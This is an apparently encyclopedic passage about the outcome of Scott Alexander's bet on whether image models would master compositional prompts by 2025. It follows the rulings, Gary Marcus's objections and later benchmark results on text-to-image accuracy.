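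DALL-E 3 had therefore drawn 11 correct images out of 50, or 22%, and still lost. If it had got 22% right on each of the five prompts, it would have won about 99% of the time, but the bet counted prompts rather than images, so eight of the nine correct cat images didn't help. One reader in 2025 misunderstood this and wrote that Vitor had predicted two or fewer successes in fifty images, a standard by which DALL-E 3 would have won easily.

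DALL-E 3 still came very close. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear whether the fox wore lipstick. Chen expected people to dispute these two rulings, so he asked members of Surge's image team to describe the pictures. In the published descriptions, the first fox was floating, and the second had its tongue out or a cherry in its mouth. The guessing test worked better here than in 2022, because Surge used it to check specific details that were already in doubt. If either picture had passed, DALL-E 3 would have had its third scene almost a year and a half before the deadline.

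On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would win the bet to Chen's satisfaction. The question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), ran from 22 December 2022 to 31 December 2023 and resolved to no. Alexander later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, though he did not say which market or when.

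The ruling made some of the forecasters angry. One asked "Are you kidding me?" and another insulted Chen. They had been predicting how strict Chen would be as well as how capable the models would be. The third scene depended on a fox's lipstick, so a more lenient judge could have made them right. One wrong answer is also weak evidence against a 90% forecast, since one in ten such forecasts should fail.

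### A pass that nobody confirmed

In September 2024 a Discord user called askwho claimed that Google's Imagen had passed the test, but did not post the pictures publicly and later couldn't remember all the details. In December another user ran the prompts on Imagen 3, published up to four images for each, and judged four of the five scenes correct, all except the raven.

Alexander counted three successes when he reviewed the December images in 2025: the cat, the farmer and the llama, which finally had a bell on its tail. He rejected the fox because he could see no lipstick on it, and the raven because the picture wasn't stained glass. Either score was enough to win, and Imagen 3 had used fewer than half of the tries the bet allowed.

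But both scorers knew the prompts when they looked at the pictures, and one of them was a party to the bet. The user who posted the images thought Chen might decide the basketball wasn't red enough. Alexander tried to get a ruling from Chen and failed, so he decided to wait for the deadline.

### Gwern's ruling

On 1 June 2025, with a reader's help, Alexander got pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. He scored them five out of five and reported that each was correct on the first try. A model that got 55% of its images right would get all five right only about one time in twenty, so GPT-4o was probably much more reliable on these prompts than DALL-E 3, unless someone picked the best of several runs. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he described as "sort of blundering about" and getting some scenes right by coincidence.

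Gwern, the judge named in the original terms, agreed that Alexander had clearly won. He accepted the basketball as red because of "the overall yellow tint" of the picture, since a red ball in yellow light can look orange on the screen. He cited colour constancy, people's tendency to see an object's colour as stable when the light on it changes. The argument is reasonable, but it requires guessing how much of the orange comes from the light, and one reader still saw an ordinary orange basketball. Surge's raters had rejected many earlier pictures over the same question.

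Readers on Astral Codex Ten found other faults. In real stained glass, metal strips hold the pieces together. One reader noticed that many of the strips in the raven picture ended without meeting another, especially around the woman's face, and thought 4/5 would be a fairer score. He or she also complained that the fox had no proper snout. Another reader thought the factory behind the cat looked more like an old boiler room, with too many pipe flanges in places where they made no sense, but agreed that Alexander had won.

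GPT-4o would have fallen below the threshold only if a judge had upheld at least three of these complaints, and it would then have had nine more tries at each failed prompt. So the win looks safe, even if a panel as strict as Surge's might not have given those pictures full marks. Gwern judged alone and knew the prompts, as Alexander had in 2022, but this time the result did not depend on whether a single doubtful bell or robot counted.

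### Vitor's complaint

Alexander announced the result on 8 July 2025, and Vitor conceded in the comments. Vitor thought he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and that the five examples had been a bit too easy. He added that he would have won if the bet had run for two years instead of three. He was probably right, since Surge had failed DALL-E 3 five months before the two-year mark and askwho's unconfirmed pass came three months after it.

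Vitor was unhappy about how Alexander had treated him. Alexander had not contacted him before claiming victory in 2022, and Vitor woke up to find hundreds of comments discussing the bet as if it were over. He had no blog or company and found it hard to push back, so his first response was mild. He came to feel that Alexander had used him as "a prop" for producing more posts, while saving the real exchange of ideas for better-known people. Alexander also wrote in his new post that Vitor had agreed robots could replace humans, which Vitor denied.

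He wrote that Alexander had apologized to "a bunch of famous people" in 2022 but never to him. But the retraction's five-word apology had named him. He may have missed it, or thought that a line in an open thread was not enough.

Alexander accepted the complaint and apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. He acknowledged that he had slightly shifted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologized for it and then claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behaviour toward "a real person who deserved to be consulted". The robots did not affect the final result, since GPT-4o had drawn the people in the original prompts.

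## What the result shows about compositionality and scaling

Alexander began his July 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten by recalling a bet that AI "would master image compositionality" by June 2025, though the terms required much less than mastery. He won because GPT-4o drew the five scenes, but five scenes can't show that image models will correctly combine any objects and relations a user names. Even if the models can do this, their size might not be the reason.

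### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he accused Alexander of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then acts as if he had proved a bolder one. Here the modest claim was that AI could draw certain scenes, and the bolder one was that it had mastered compositionality.

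Marcus thought five prompts were too few to support the bolder claim, since many mechanisms could produce the same few pictures. The prompts had also been public for three years, so they, or answers to them, may have entered the model's training data, a problem known as data contamination. He argued that developers could also fix any known failure by making extra training examples, without solving the general problem. He had no evidence that OpenAI had done this for the raven or the fox.

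He then tried his own prompt, asking GPT-4o for a row of five figures on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o never got the whole scene right in four attempts. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o had not mastered compositionality, but weak evidence that it had merely memorized the bet's prompts. The stage scene has about twice as many details as the raven scene, and some, like the five-legged dog, rarely appear in pictures, so a model that had never encountered either prompt would probably do worse on Marcus's. Marcus also reported a success on a scene closer in difficulty to the bet's, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

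Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that it was "trivial to demonstrate" that GPT-4o succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and pointed to an example in the comments. One reader changed the shapes and colours in a stack of blocks that Marcus had used in 2022 and got a correct picture, then asked for a horse riding a cowboy and got that too. A few successes that people chose to report don't show how often the model succeeds, but a model that had only memorized five scenes would not have produced them.

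Publicity had not helped much with the best-known prompt, either. In June 2025, three years after making the example famous, Marcus asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut, and it failed all four times. He reported this in *Image generation*, along with a picture of a watch that did not show the intended time of 3:20. Image models tend to draw watches at 10:10, the usual time in advertisements.

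Alexander thought he had already dealt with Marcus's other objections. His victory post included a harder prompt that GPT-4o got slightly wrong, which Marcus did not mention in his reply. The prompt described a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The fox was reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. Alexander compared the failure to that of a person trying to keep a long description in working memory after hearing it once. He noted that AIs, like people, can often multiply two-digit numbers "in their heads" but not three-digit ones.

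Alexander admitted that he could not prove this, and that the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time. This seriously weakens the comparison, because a person who can reread the prompt doesn't have to remember it. He expected the trouble to go away once an AI could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then draw the rest. He thought that might require new skills such as planning, which developers might add by hand or which might emerge from scaling and training. This position left more room for Marcus's view than Alexander's 2022 comment that "you really do just need scale".

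### Accuracy as scenes get longer

Tests with many prompts and a fixed way of grading are better evidence than either man's examples. GenEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, has 553 simple prompts, some of which involve two objects in different colours. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports how people graded eight models' pictures for these prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5% right, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, got 93.1%. The benchmark's automatic grader gave Gemini only 75.4%, because its software was trained on older photographs and misidentified objects in newer pictures, such as labelling another model's correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird.

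Developers can train for a test like this without copying it. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes training a model on prompts in GenEval's format, none of which matched the 553 test prompts. It also uses a newer benchmark, partly because contamination or training for the test might have inflated GenEval scores, which is close to what Marcus was worried about.

Kamath and colleagues created the newer benchmark, GenEval 2, by filling templates with random words to make 800 prompts, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". They counted each object, attribute, relation or number as one "atom", so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The prompts range from three to ten atoms, with 100 at each length, and a picture passes only if every atom is right. All eight models came out before the benchmark, so they are unlikely to have trained on its prompts.

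| Atoms in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, fully correct | Expected if each atom had an independent 84.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 42% | 43% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 18% | 31% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% |
| 9 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 4% | 18% |

Gemini got 84.4% of all atoms right, and the last column shows the results we would expect if it made independent errors at that rate. Gemini's actual results are close to these up to six atoms, so independent errors are enough to explain them. From seven atoms on, Gemini did worse than expected. Crowded scenes may make each detail harder to get right, as Alexander's comparison with working memory would suggest. Longer prompts may also contain more numbers and spatial relations, which Gemini got right only about 70% of the time, compared with 99% for objects and 91% for attributes. With about 50 pictures at each length,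 some of the difference could be chance.

The raven prompt has about as many details as the seven-atom prompts. With ten independent tries at each of the bet's prompts, a model that got only 18% of images right would still win the bet about 98% of the time.

The random prompts also answer part of Marcus's objection. Gemini could not have looked up a picture of a metal flamingo next to a green bagel, yet it drew more than half of the shortest scenes correctly. Attribute-binding errors, in which a property goes to the wrong object, as happened with the lipstick in 2022, had become much less common, although they made up many of the remaining attribute errors.

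Kamath and colleagues had people grade pictures but not draw them, so there is no human baseline. Alexander wrote that a smart human can complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt. That seems right for someone with enough time, if artistic skill doesn't count, but nobody has measured how often people leave something out on a first attempt.

Researchers have tested more recent models mainly on harder prompts. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) used 48 descriptions of real photographs, which a language model had picked as the hardest of about 7,000. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored about 65. The two leaders lost points mainly for miscounted objects and malformed shapes. These scores include partial credit, so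 a picture with one mistake could still score well.

Nano Banana Pro did much worse when Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested it in *GenOlympiad* on 801 prompts designed to be as hard as possible. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Nano Banana Pro met every hard requirement in 23.9% of the tasks they scored, the best result for any image model. GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator for developers, did so in 5.2%.

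OpenAI's newest image model did better than that. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that the model was better at "understanding complex visual instructions", and Hu and colleagues gave it a score of 14.9%, up from 10.2% for the previous version. The prompts were meant to be hard, so these figures don't show how often the models fail at ordinary requests. Some prompts also test arithmetic or physics as much as compositionality.

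### What changed besides size

Image models rely on a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into numbers to guide the image. DALL-E 2 used CLIP, which can usually match a picture to its caption without recording which of two cubes is red, because few captions differ only in that detail. CLIP also reads only 77 tokens, or pieces of words, so it cuts off long prompts.

Many later models use a language model as the encoder, and a language model has to keep track of who did what to whom to predict text. For example, of the two models in *CCG Diffusion* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, while the newer Sana uses Google's language model Gemma 2.

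Training captions also changed. Web captions often name only the main subject of a picture. OpenAI had another model write detailed captions and trained DALL-E 3 mostly on those, so its training data included many more examples of which object had which property.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI built image generation into the language model. Fortune (2025) reported the launch in March, although Alexander's post dates it to May. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step. GPT-4o's generator is autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. The same network that interprets the prompt can therefore help draw the picture.

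OpenAI made another change in April 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.0. The model plans the composition and reasons about where things should go before drawing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. This is part of what Alexander had said might be needed.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Comparisons of models that share a design but differ in size have had mixed results. Google trained Parti at four sizes in 2022, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, followed complicated prompts best. But when Hu and colleagues tested Sana at 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters, it scored 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.0%. Those prompts were far too hard for all three versions, so the scores are weak evidence about whether size helps with easier scenes.

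Hu and colleagues left GPT-Image-2.5 unchanged but had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrite the prompts first, which raised the score from 14.9% to 33.0%. A smaller model designed for rewriting prompts raised it only to 15.1%, so longer wording alone was not enough. Sol helped most when the image model had to work something out before drawing, as with the dice, where the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. On spatial and 3D prompts, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Many of the failures therefore came from not working out what to draw, while the spatial failures may have more to do with the drawing itself.

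This fits Alexander's first guess better than his later prediction. He first guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems, and later predicted that a much larger DALL-E would be enough. In September 2022 he had already made a looser claim, that Imagen was some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough for gains in compositionality. "Normal progress" could include new encoders, better captions and many other changes. Scale still contributed indirectly, because it was one of the reasons language models improved.

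The GenOlympiad results also give Marcus some support. The best score, 40.5%, came from GPT-6 Astra, which wrote programs to draw the pictures instead of generating them directly, although its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image models. A program can place exactly 23 dice and add up their faces, so explicit symbols helped, as Marcus would expect. But the language model wrote the programs itself, without anyone supplying the rules for each scene by hand.

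*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) argues that simple scaling cannot close the gap. It points out that training data contain almost no explicit negations, which would make it hard for a model of any size to learn what "no wheels" means. It also argues that attention, the mechanism these networks use to relate parts of their input to each other, is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. This second claim is harder to accept, since language models built on attention write working programs.

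### The 2027 forecast

Marcus ended his July 2025 reply by offering Alexander another bet. In less than an hour, he had found half a dozen failures that would be evident even to a teenager. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in ..." (large language models). Alexander had invited people who disagreed with him to bet, but his published answer did not mention Marcus's offer, and the two do not seem to have agreed on a bet since.

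Davis, an old collaborator of Marcus's, had just found a large improvement in image generation. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he tried 17 old prompts on GPT-4o, including seven from a 2022 essay by Marcus. He allowed three attempts at each and explained what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT failed four of the prompts in July 2025, down from 11 in November 2024. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge, but not a bicycle with no wheels and an intact chain. It also failed the one new prompt, a bicycle with both pedals visible.

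By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could put the horse on top of the astronaut. Willison (2026) posted its picture of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The model also added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which nobody had asked for.

Other failures were still easy to find. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus reported that the same model had labelled a bicycle's large rear gear as the rear brake, and that its label for a spoke pointed at blank space. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider without its left front leg and got one missing a different leg, though no earlier model had come as close.

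Marcus's forecast has about a year left to run, and he will probably be right if prompts designed to be difficult count. OpenAI's score on GenOlympiad almost tripled in the roughly 18 months between GPT-4o's generator and Images 2.5, but even if it tripled again, the model would still fail more than half of those prompts. It is less certain that someone will still be able to find obvious errors in ordinary scenes within an hour. As with his GPT-4 offer, Marcus did not specify a failure rate. He also did not say whether a model would be allowed to write a program to draw the scene or check its own picture before answering. Even if failures are still easy to find, the cause may be the part of the system that draws rather than a limit inherent in language models.
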